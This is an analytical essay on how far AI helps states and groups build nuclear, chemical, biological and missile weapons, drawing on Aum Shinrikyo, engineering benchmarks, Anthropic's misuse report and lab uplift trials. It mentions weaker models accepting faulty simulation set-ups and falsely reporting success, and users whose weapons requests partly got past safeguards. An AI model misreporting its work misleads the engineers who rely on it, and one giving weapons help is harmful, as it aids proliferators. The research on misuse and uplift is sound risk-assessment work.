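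Aum Shinrikyo helps show what holds back non-state groups, because its sarin killed people while its biological weapons failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed former members, thinks one reason is that making the two kinds of weapon requires different skills. He says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a person with appropriate chemical training can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The head of the biological programme had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria.

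Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the failure of the cult's biological programme "over determined", meaning that if one problem had not stopped the cult, another probably would have. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful organism or toxin. A knowledgeable adviser might have noticed this, but he expects the cult would then have failed at production or delivery. To change the outcome, AI would have had to improve several steps, including some that depended on practical skill.

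The cult also had a habit of ignoring bad news, which could have made advice less useful. It went ahead with its attacks even though its own tests of one biological product showed no harmful effect. Senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the leader, Shoko Asahara, much as Iraq's scientists misled Saddam. Asahara could have used an AI model to identify doubtful reports, but he would have had to ask it about them.

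Some of the delay came from fear of the police rather than lack of knowledge. In late 1990, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police didn't know about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and did not revive the biological work until 1992. Faster research could not have recovered that time, although it might have let the cult get further before the arrests.

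Unusually, Aum kept trying after repeated failures. In the five-step example, making three independent attempts at the whole project instead of one would raise the chance of at least one success from 8% to 22%. With AI's help on two steps, the chance would rise from 17% to 44%. A group that persistent could therefore gain a great deal from AI even if each attempt remained likely to fail, provided nobody stopped it between attempts.

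## Can AI take over engineering design and precision manufacturing?

Much of the knowledge that a nuclear or missile programme lacks is about engineering, such as how to shape a part, predict how it will behave and find out why it broke. Civilian engineers face the same problems, so tests of AI on civilian work give some idea of how much of this knowledge AI could supply.

Engineers usually design in a loop. They start with a specification, which sets out what the part must do and how big, heavy or expensive it may be. They build a three-dimensional model of the part in computer-aided design (CAD) software and simulate how it will respond to force, heat or flowing liquid. They revise the model and simulate it again until the results look good enough. A workshop then makes a prototype, and engineers test it and often revise the model again based on what they learn.

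AI agents can now do much of the work between the specification and the prototype. People still decide what to ask for, check that the simulation describes the real problem, and make and test the part.

### Redesigning a part by simulation

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that doctors expand with a balloon to hold an artery open. The agent had to reduce the strain in the stent's bends, where the metal deforms most, without making the expanded tube narrower or using more metal. It could change about 1,650 values in the CAD model but could run only 15 simulations, each taking about two hours.

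Conventional optimisation programs struggle with that combination. One standard method would need more than 1,600 simulations to start, so an engineer normally has to choose first which few values to change. GPT-6 Astra made that choice itself and cut the main measure of strain by 32%. Using the model cost $19. Tosca, an industrial optimisation program, cut it by about 10% with the same number of simulations and then stopped improving.

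In a further test, Starostina and colleagues shuffled the strain figures among the bends. The agent then predicted the highest strain where the false figures put it, and stopped aiming its changes at the bends that were actually the most strained. It was evidently using the results and not just recalling published stent designs. Its advantage depended on the problem, and a good conventional optimiser was competitive with it on a single bend with only four adjustable values.

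One of the agent's earlier designs had 25% less strain than the original in the basic simulation, but 14% less in a more realistic one that also modeled squeezing the stent down before use and damage to the metal. Damage at the worst spot still fell by 63% in the more realistic simulation. A manufactured stent could differ from both simulations because both the metal and the cutting vary.

Before the agent started, people also did the essential work of describing the stent's shape as a set of adjustable values and writing the simulation set-up. Starostina and colleagues kept the set-up work with people because weaker models accepted faulty set-ups and reported success. A proliferator short of experienced engineers would have trouble with this step, because someone who can't recognise a bad simulation may end up with a design optimised for the wrong problem.

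The time AI saves could depend heavily on the quality of the simulations. Suppose, for illustration, that a team needs five rounds of design, each with two weeks at the computer and six weeks to make and test a prototype, for a total of 40 weeks. If AI cuts the computer time to almost nothing, the work still takes about 30 weeks. If the simulations are also good enough for the team to skip two of the prototypes, it takes about 18. Good simulations need measurements of how the actual materials behave, which a new programme may not have.

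### How well AI draws parts

AI agents' scores on CAD benchmarks vary widely with what the agent starts with and how it uses the software. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) tests whether agents can produce CAD models that an engineer can go on editing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% overall, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 5. Nearly all the improvement came from rebuilding parts from engineering drawings, where the score rose by 22 points to 85%. On the remaining tasks, which ask agents to create a part or to create and then edit one, Opus 5.5 averaged about 45%.

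AI therefore seems better at copying a part from an existing drawing than at producing one from a request. This would help a state that had obtained another country's drawings more than one starting from nothing. But if the drawings were flawed, as those Khan stole were, accurate copies would have the same flaws.

*CUAWright* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, also did worse at generating parts than at editing them, scoring 37% for generation and 59% for editing on CADGenBench, another test of CAD skill. The model's overall score of 46% rose by a few points when it used a simpler interface, so part of any such score reflects the tools rather than the model.

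The tools probably matter even more in the harshest of these tests. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, a free CAD program. The agents had to use the program's graphical interface, as a person would, instead of writing code. The best agent completed 17.5% of the tasks, while a human expert completed 87%. Some of the other agents' parts looked right but failed checks on their dimensions or on how the agent had constructed them.

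Dong and colleagues argue that working through the screen is an important skill because engineers read much of a design's state from what they see there. That justifies testing the skill, but it gives less reason to think that AI can do only 17.5% of design work, since a proliferator could let the agent write code instead.

| Test | Task | AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starostina and colleagues | Redesign a stent within 15 simulations | 32% less strain | About 10% less with an industrial optimiser |
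| *Parametric CAD Bench v3* | Rebuild parts from drawings | 85% | 63% for the earlier Claude model |
| *Parametric CAD Bench v3* | Create parts, or create and edit them | About 45% on average | About 43% for the earlier Claude model |
| *CUAWright* | Generate and edit parts on CADGenBench | 46% for GPT-5.5 | A few points more with a simpler interface |
| Dong and colleagues | Complete design tasks through the software's screen | 17.5% | 87% for a human expert |

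Most of these tests check a part's shape and construction, but a part can have the right shape and still not work. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) asks agents to design mechanisms from 46 families and checks in simulation whether they work. It found that models that were good at visual 3D modelling were not necessarily good at designing things that work. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) introduced a similar benchmark of 50 engineering briefs, which checks whether the finished assembly meets physical as well as geometric requirements. Researchers are thus starting to measure whether AI designs would work, which matters to a weapons programme, but these tests still run only on computers.

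### Calculation without hardware

AI has improved most clearly at calculation. In February 2025, AI could not solve most of the research-level physics problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers first looked wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions.

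GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems without internet access. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Open-weight models did much worse even with internet access. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. But solving half of a set of research calculations is still a lot for a model that anyone can download.

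A state with few theoretical physicists could now obtain many of the calculations it once would have needed them to do, but this might not save much time. Engineers designed the basic centrifuge of the 1960s with far less computing power than any government has today, so calculation probably did not hold back most later programmes.

*TheoPhysEval* also tests only one part of research. Each problem has a definite answer, and somebody has already worked out what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues point out that scientists must first choose a theory and ask a useful question about it before they get to such a calculation. In their experience, agents are not good at switching to an easier, related problem when the first is too hard. None of the 50 problems required an agent to build or measure anything, so a score of 98% doesn't show that AI could get a machine to work.

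The one problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, the reverse of calculating a curve from an equation. Finding a fault in a machine also requires working backwards, from the symptoms to the cause. One artificial problem with a partly misleading question is too little evidence that AI is bad at working backwards, but a high score on forward calculations doesn't show that AI is good at it.

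### From the file to the part

To make a metal part, a workshop usually turns the CAD model into instructions for a machine tool, which cuts away the unwanted metal. The drawing gives each dimension a tolerance, which is how far the finished part may deviate from it. Tools wear down, metal expands as it warms, and batches of material differ, so experienced machinists measure the parts as they go and adjust the machine.

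Suppose a part is usable only if all 20 of its important dimensions are right, and a workshop gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 67% of its parts (0.98²⁰) will be usable. For a better workshop that gets each dimension right 99.5% of the time, the figure is about 90%. The two workshops may have identical drawings, so an AI that only improves the drawing can't close the gap.

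A 3D printer builds a part in layers from a digital file and takes over some of the machinist's job. It can also make some shapes that a cutting tool could not.

The main difficulty with metal printing is the quality of the material. A machinist starts with a block of metal whose properties the supplier has usually tested. A printer forms the metal as it shapes the part, and can leave small pores, badly joined layers or trapped stresses inside. Two parts printed from the same file may differ because the printers or the batches of powder differed. A small hidden flaw that is tolerable in a bracket might cause a part that has to withstand high stress for years to fail.

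Inspectors can't see most of these flaws from outside. They can X-ray the parts, which gets harder as parts get larger or denser, or break samples to test their strength. Breaking samples shows how good the process is on average but can't show whether the next part has a flaw. Aircraft manufacturers therefore keep the machine, material and settings the same and test many samples before they trust a printed part. Printers have improved since Montgomery's assessment, but a newcomer would still have to do much of this testing itself, because an AI-designed file doesn't include the results.

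### Learning what normal looks like

Factories already use AI to detect faults in machines. Sensors record a machine's vibration, temperature, pressure or electric current while it runs. Software learns the normal pattern from these readings and raises an alarm when new readings depart from it.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not necessarily what. Software can diagnose the fault if it has records of earlier faults whose causes engineers have identified. Otherwise, an engineer has to interpret the readings. Someone then corrects the fault, perhaps by replacing a worn bearing or changing a setting, and checks that the readings return to normal. In some factories, software also predicts the quality of the product and adjusts the settings before anything goes wrong.

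He and Degtyarev (2023), in *AI and atoms*, argue that both methods could make producing nuclear material cheaper, safer and more efficient, but only if the operator has data from the machines and computer systems involved. An established producer may have years of such records, but a newcomer doesn't because its plant has never run properly.

This makes the method least useful when a newcomer most needs it. If engineers train the software on data from a new plant's troubled first months, it will treat the faults as normal. Records from other plants help only if the machines, materials and sensors are similar. That is often true of ordinary pumps and motors, which thousands of factories use, but much less often of specialised equipment. Engineers could also simulate faults, but the software would then learn only the ones they thought of.

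Such fault-finding software therefore favours states that already produce nuclear material, which fits the surveyed specialists' view that AI improves efficiency more than it widens access. He and Degtyarev also propose that governments control the transfer of production data and the computing systems that AI needs. They don't think governments can control the algorithms, which are available worldwide.

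A general-purpose model can help without a long record from the plant. An engineer can describe a failure, supply the readings from one test and ask for likely causes. The model then suggests explanations and further tests to choose between them. It might miss a slow drift that specially trained software would notice, but a newcomer can use it on the first day. The newcomer still needs working instruments and staff who can carry out the tests.

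### The 2023 search for civilian matches

He and Degtyarev also examined how far civilian AI already overlapped with nuclear production. They listed equipment critical to enriching uranium and to separating plutonium from spent fuel (reprocessing), then searched public sources for uses of AI on the same or similar equipment, inside or outside the nuclear industry.

*Appendix 1. Existing AI applications to nuclear material production critical equipment*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists equipment in a table of 71 rows, 25 of which (35%) contain at least one use of AI. Of those 25 rows, 21 include uses from outside the nuclear industry and six include uses from inside it, with two rows including both.

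Some of the matches are loose. One match for gas centrifuges is software that adjusts the centrifuges used in olive-oil production, which are very different machines. Other matches appear more than once because several enrichment methods need similar equipment. The same two projects on compressor blades account for three of the 25 rows. Most of the civilian matches are for equipment that many industries use, such as pumps, valves and heat exchangers, and most of the rows for specialised nuclear equipment are blank.

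AI might be able to help with equipment whose row is blank, because He and Degtyarev describe their search as selective and the table as an incomplete template. Where a row is filled, the civilian software might need data that a proliferator can't get. The 35% figure is therefore a rough measure of where civilian AI projects existed in 2023, not of how much of an enrichment plant AI could design or run.

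The bigger change since 2023 is that engineers don't always need a separate AI program for each kind of machine. Most of the matches in the table are specialised tools, but GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, redesigned a stent using data from simulations that ran as it worked. The same model could at least attempt design work on equipment in many of the blank rows, so a new count would probably find more matches but be less informative. Monitoring would still need plant data. The stent redesign also doesn't show that a general model would succeed with equipment whose behaviour is hard to simulate, or that its developer would allow it to be used for that work.

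### A missile project in Yemen

Benchmarks can't show whether people building weapons find AI useful. The best public evidence on that is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The users in Yemen attempted three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. None of these was a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, but states use missiles to deliver such weapons, which is partly why many governments restrict exports of missile technology.

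Claude wrote code for guidance and control, which steer a missile and keep it stable in flight, and helped test the code in simulation. The users ran several copies of the model at once and gave them separate jobs, such as coding, research and review. Anthropic says the users employed Claude "in place of human software engineers", which is close to what Allison and Herzog mean by knowledge substitution. The company's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

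The users built and test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours they asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they put a working weapon into service, and it reports no test of either of the larger missiles. It also found that the group had made a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so the users kept some of their capability after Anthropic closed their accounts.

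Anthropic has not identified the group, saying only that it was in northern Yemen. That location makes the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the area, the obvious candidates, and the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the context makes clear that Anthropic's report means them. A Houthi official quoted in El Deeb's (2026) Associated Press story, *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources for its weapons.

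How much time Claude saved them is unclear, because nobody knows how the same group would have done without it and Anthropic saw only part of the programme. The failed test launch doesn't settle the question. The group might have got that far without Claude, and the failure doesn't mean the help was worthless, since early rockets often fail and the next one might have flown. According to Anthropic, the users in its weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware and experience with it. If the group did belong to the Houthis, it was part of a movement that already had drones and missiles. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can do software work for an existing weapons team, but little evidence of what it could do for people starting with neither skills nor equipment.

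### Software, paperwork and parts

In the other weapons-development cases, Claude also produced mainly software and documents. A small team of Russia-based freelancers used it to write software for a drone swarm, which they tested in simulation and loaded onto real circuit boards. A user in China drafted a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a torpedo-defence system, along with parts of its control software. Another user built software for planning attacks on air defences and jamming radar.

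AI is well suited to writing software because the model's output is the product, or a large part of it. A user can run new code within minutes and paste the error message back to the model, whereas each correction to a metal part may require a workshop and a new test. Weapons that depend heavily on software could therefore benefit from AI sooner than a centrifuge plant would.

Anthropic's companion study, *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), had models write flight software for a simulated drone and improve it after each attempt. In one task, the best model's software hit a parked, highly visible target on 80% of launches, but its hit rate across all settings was only 20%. Software from Kimi K3, an open-weight model, hit on less than 2% of launches overall. Anthropic acknowledges that nothing can replace tests with real hardware,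 and expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain important constraints for now.

AI can also do the office work of buying parts. In one case, someone in Russia used Claude to research suppliers and draft documents for dual-use goods, probably for government and military customers. With this help, one procurement clerk could send many more enquiries. This reduces the work of searching, but it doesn't increase the supply of rare machines, and suppliers must still agree to sell them.

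### The biological cases

The misuse report also describes the five biological cases that Kaelber mentions. Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists, and does not claim that they intended harm. Two cases involved research that could make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. One involved a grant application about how certain viruses overcome the body's defences, and the other two involved computer studies of venoms and toxins, largely with stated medical aims.

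Most of the help was desk work, such as planning studies, analysing data and writing. In one of the virus cases, the safeguards confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical. In the grant case, the stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The safeguards allowed this because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. They also allowed most of the toxin work. Anthropic had designed them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were trained scientists studying new compounds.

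These cases are evidence of expert uplift more than novice uplift, but they don't establish how common such uplift is. Anthropic chose the most notable examples, and it can see only what people do with its own models. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company takes the five cases as a sign that state-linked researchers want to use its models for dual-use work, not that an attack is imminent. In one of the virus cases, it inferred from drafts users shared that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal, but it could not see what happened in the laboratory.

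## Does AI advice help people do laboratory work?

A randomised trial can measure how much AI advice helps people do laboratory work, which misuse cases can't. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give AI to one group and compare how much laboratory work each completes. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI.

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results.

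### 153 beginners in a real laboratory

The trial recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models. Then 77 participants were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological questions switched off.

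The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive through several generations, assemble DNA from supplied pieces, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Participants chose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, but could not ask another person for help. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

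The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### What nine successes can rule out

With only nine successes in total, chance could have given the AI users the two more they needed to come out ahead. Hong and colleagues estimate that the AI users' success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut people's chances by about three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

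The researchers had planned for much higher success rates than they saw, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The result is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. The median forecaster expected each AI user to have a 27% chance of finishing. If that had been right, the chance that four or fewer of the 77 would finish was about one in a million. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

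This bears on the forecast by Righetti, who later helped write up the trial, because his higher risk estimate assumed a gain of 10 percentage points from AI. Based on the published counts, the difference between the trial's two groups was probably between 10 points in favour of the internet and 7 points in favour of AI, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of the gain he assumed. The comparison is loose, though, because most participants were still students, the tasks were different, and some people might have succeeded with more time.

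### Signs of a smaller benefit

AI users did better on growing cells than on any other task. Of the AI users, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI users finished about six days earlier with fewer attempts. If AI made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would turn up about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was 80% to 63%, which is statistically significant. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for this. If the four tests were independent, a tool that made no difference would show a statistically significant benefit on at least one task nearly one time in five.

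Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for each task's difficulty and each person's skill. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which would raise a 20% chance of success to 28%. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

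Small gains on each task could compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The model's estimate for completing all three central tasks was only 1.32. A likely reason is that AI helped more with some tasks than others, and a person who grows cells more easily still fails if the DNA is wrong.

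AI users tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last step of assembling DNA. Some of those who got further might have finished in a longer trial.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Better training in how to use the models might therefore have produced a larger effect.

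The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Outside the trial, a novice would also have to find and equip a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project, but could study at home, ask other people and take longer than eight weeks. These differences affect how many novices would succeed in practice, but they don't show whether AI would help more or less than it did in the trial.

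### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Most expected more people in both groups to succeed than actually did, and thought AI would make a clear difference.

| Median forecast of the share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
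| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The institute warns against reading much into the differences between groups because there were only 17 virologists. The virologists' main mistake seems to have been overestimating beginners rather than misjudging AI's effect. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed without AI, and their two medians imply that AI would raise success by only a third, close to the trial's pooled estimate. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Experienced virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners.

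Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. They now expected 7% of AI users to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The 2026 figure is about the same as the success rate without AI in the original trial. Half of the forecasters gave a 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, but with 77 people in a group, chance alone could easily move the result of a repeat by three points.

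The median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the institute's own count, 26 of the 65 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although its summary says that most lowered theirs slightly.

The forecasters also said that if a new trial in 2026 found that 25% of AI users succeeded, compared with only 5% of the internet group, their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in beginners' success would thus roughly double their estimate. They must think the rest of the risk depends on things that a laboratory trial doesn't measure, such as accidents, motives and what trained people can already do.

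### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The trial seemed to support the view that the need for tacit knowledge is a barrier to novices, but this assumes that the model gave good advice. Lack of practical skill is the obvious explanation only when a beginner fails despite good advice.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this assumption with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used the trial's records to reconstruct what each participant did and when, and read the conversations with the models. They began with DNA assembly because its first step needs no manual skill. Participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces would fit together and which method to use, and a good enough model could do that on a computer.

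In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials appeared to have requested the right ones. Only 12 made the correct DNA, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the laboratory work. But many participants had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt, and found that 27 people had used the wrong pieces and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

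| AI group, DNA assembly | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Appeared to have a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

More than half of the 60 therefore had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have made the correct DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how many of the others would have failed even with a workable plan.

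In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong supplies. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. This could explain why the final step of assembling DNA was the only step that fewer people completed in the AI group than in the internet group.

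The recount makes model error a larger part of the explanation and tacit knowledge a smaller one. Tacit knowledge is still part of it, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The beginners' lack of training also mattered, because a trained biologist would have been more likely to notice the wrong advice. But which pieces of DNA fit together is ordinary written knowledge, and a better model can supply it.

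Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes. These models also handle badly written questions much better, which matters because a beginner may omit information the model needs or fail to ask the right question. If wrong advice held people back in 2025, a new trial could well find a larger benefit, and the forecast of 7% for 2026 looks too low. But the reanalysis compared the quality of advice, and people who get better advice might still fail later in the work for a different reason.

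Whether the main obstacle is tacit knowledge or model error also affects what governments should worry about. Rodriguez and colleagues, quoted in *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026), write that if tacit knowledge really is insurmountable, biosecurity specialists should focus more on trained insiders and on the misuse of commercial laboratories that run experiments for clients. If the main obstacle is model error, each new generation of models could weaken it.

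### How long practical skill takes to learn

Beginners would still have to learn manual skills even with a perfect adviser. Jia and colleagues, who also write for SecureBio, think people exaggerate this barrier by lumping very different skills together. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably and recognise common faults takes weeks to months, in their estimate. Learning to adapt a procedure to new equipment or local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

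The trial gives some support to the first part of that scale. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because it requires careful technique and the ability to notice when cells look unhealthy. Yet 55% of the internet group managed it without a teacher or AI. Elsewhere in the essay, as quoted in Turner's *October 2026 links* (2026), Jia and colleagues estimate that people can learn such techniques in days and become competent within a few weeks. This seems optimistic for people working alone, since 45% of the internet group had not succeeded after eight weeks.

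Jia and colleagues' scale of difficulty also fits the history of state programmes better than the essay's title suggests. The adaptation work at Stepnogorsk falls at the difficult end, where they agree that skill is a barrier. But they think the simplest attacks would not require that skill, because dangerous pathogens already exist in nature. They add that someone who learned basic techniques would not immediately be able to develop a biological weapon.

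SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* goes further and says that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into a form that others can use. This fits Brent and McKelvey's view that much tacit knowledge has simply not been written down. But both essays and part of the reanalysis come from the same organisation, so they are not three independent reasons to doubt the tacit-knowledge barrier.

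### A smaller trial and a larger gain on screen

Before the Active Site results appeared, Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a small protein. Some had an AI reasoning model, and the others had only the internet. The results favoured the group with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

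With only ten people, the trial could hardly have shown a clear difference between the groups. If four of five AI users had succeeded and only one of five others, luck alone would still produce a gap that large in AI's favour about one time in ten. The pilot was useful mainly as practice for larger trials. It also had participants do the laboratory work, whereas most earlier studies had only asked people to write plans.

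AI appears to help much more when the work is answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had taken four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some novices probably ignored good answers or asked poor questions.

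*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, points out that the novices' accuracy rose from only about 5% to 17%. That is about a 3.4-fold increase, so the published figure of 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the tests. Assisted novices still got about five out of six answers wrong, and a single wrong answer can ruin a project, as many of Active Site's participants found with their DNA.

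The pooled estimate for laboratory tasks was 1.42. Its upper limit, 2.62, was just below the lower limit in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The studies used different people, tasks and measures, so the gap between their results does not measure exactly how much of the benefit is lost in laboratory work. But the gap suggests that forecasters should not assume a fourfold gain on a test means a fourfold gain in the laboratory.

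Zhang and colleagues also asked participants about safeguards, and nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. Unlike Active Site's participants, they used models with safeguards still in place.

### What experts gain

All of these trials measured how much AI helps novices, but AI companies have also tested experts. In an early OpenAI study, Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) gave planning tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old.

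Newer models seem to help experts more. In Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD biologists with AI scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports another trial with PhD biologists. The average score was 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. But the assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

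These results fit the view among weapons specialists that AI adds most to what skilled people can already do. But the scores are for plans rather than laboratory work. A plan with one serious error may earn a high score and still fail, although an expert might find and correct the error during the experiment. The scores therefore can't show how much time or money AI would save an expert team.

In November 2026, OpenAI had two specialists in pandemic science test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. According to extracts quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), they tried to get it to reveal sensitive information or suggest new biological threats, and concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. But they deliberately asked simple, open-ended questions to imitate someone without specialist knowledge.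 An expert who wanted help developing an existing idea might have found the model much more useful.

### Newer models and everyday laboratory problems

A laboratory adviser should be most valuable for troubleshooting, because written instructions cannot anticipate every failure. Results from question-and-answer tests are mixed. OpenAI's o3 outperformed nearly all the tested virologists in 2025, but a 2026 OpenAI system card reports that a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a test about faults in laboratory procedures, compared with 54% for experts. How a model ranks against experts depends heavily on the questions in the test.

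Many of these tests have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from the next. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, and that recent improvements were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks. A model that gains only a few points overall may therefore have improved considerably on those difficult tasks.

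Two tests from late 2026 use records from real laboratories, which are messier than exam questions. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent has to interpret raw experimental data. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI developed the tasks with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, and the data include microscope images, plates of bacteria and instrument readings. OpenAI argues that older tests miss the ambiguity of everyday work because they use images that scientists selected for publication. A beginner whose experiment has failed will usually have a poor image and conflicting results, so this kind of test comes closer to measuring the help that Active Site's participants needed.

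The other test, *LabBench* (2026), measures how well AI agents decide what a research project should do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. They gave the agents the information available at the time, hid what the laboratory had decided, and graded each answer against 20 to 22 criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, though Astra typically took five minutes per task and Opus 35. The weakest of the five agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash, met 18.4%.

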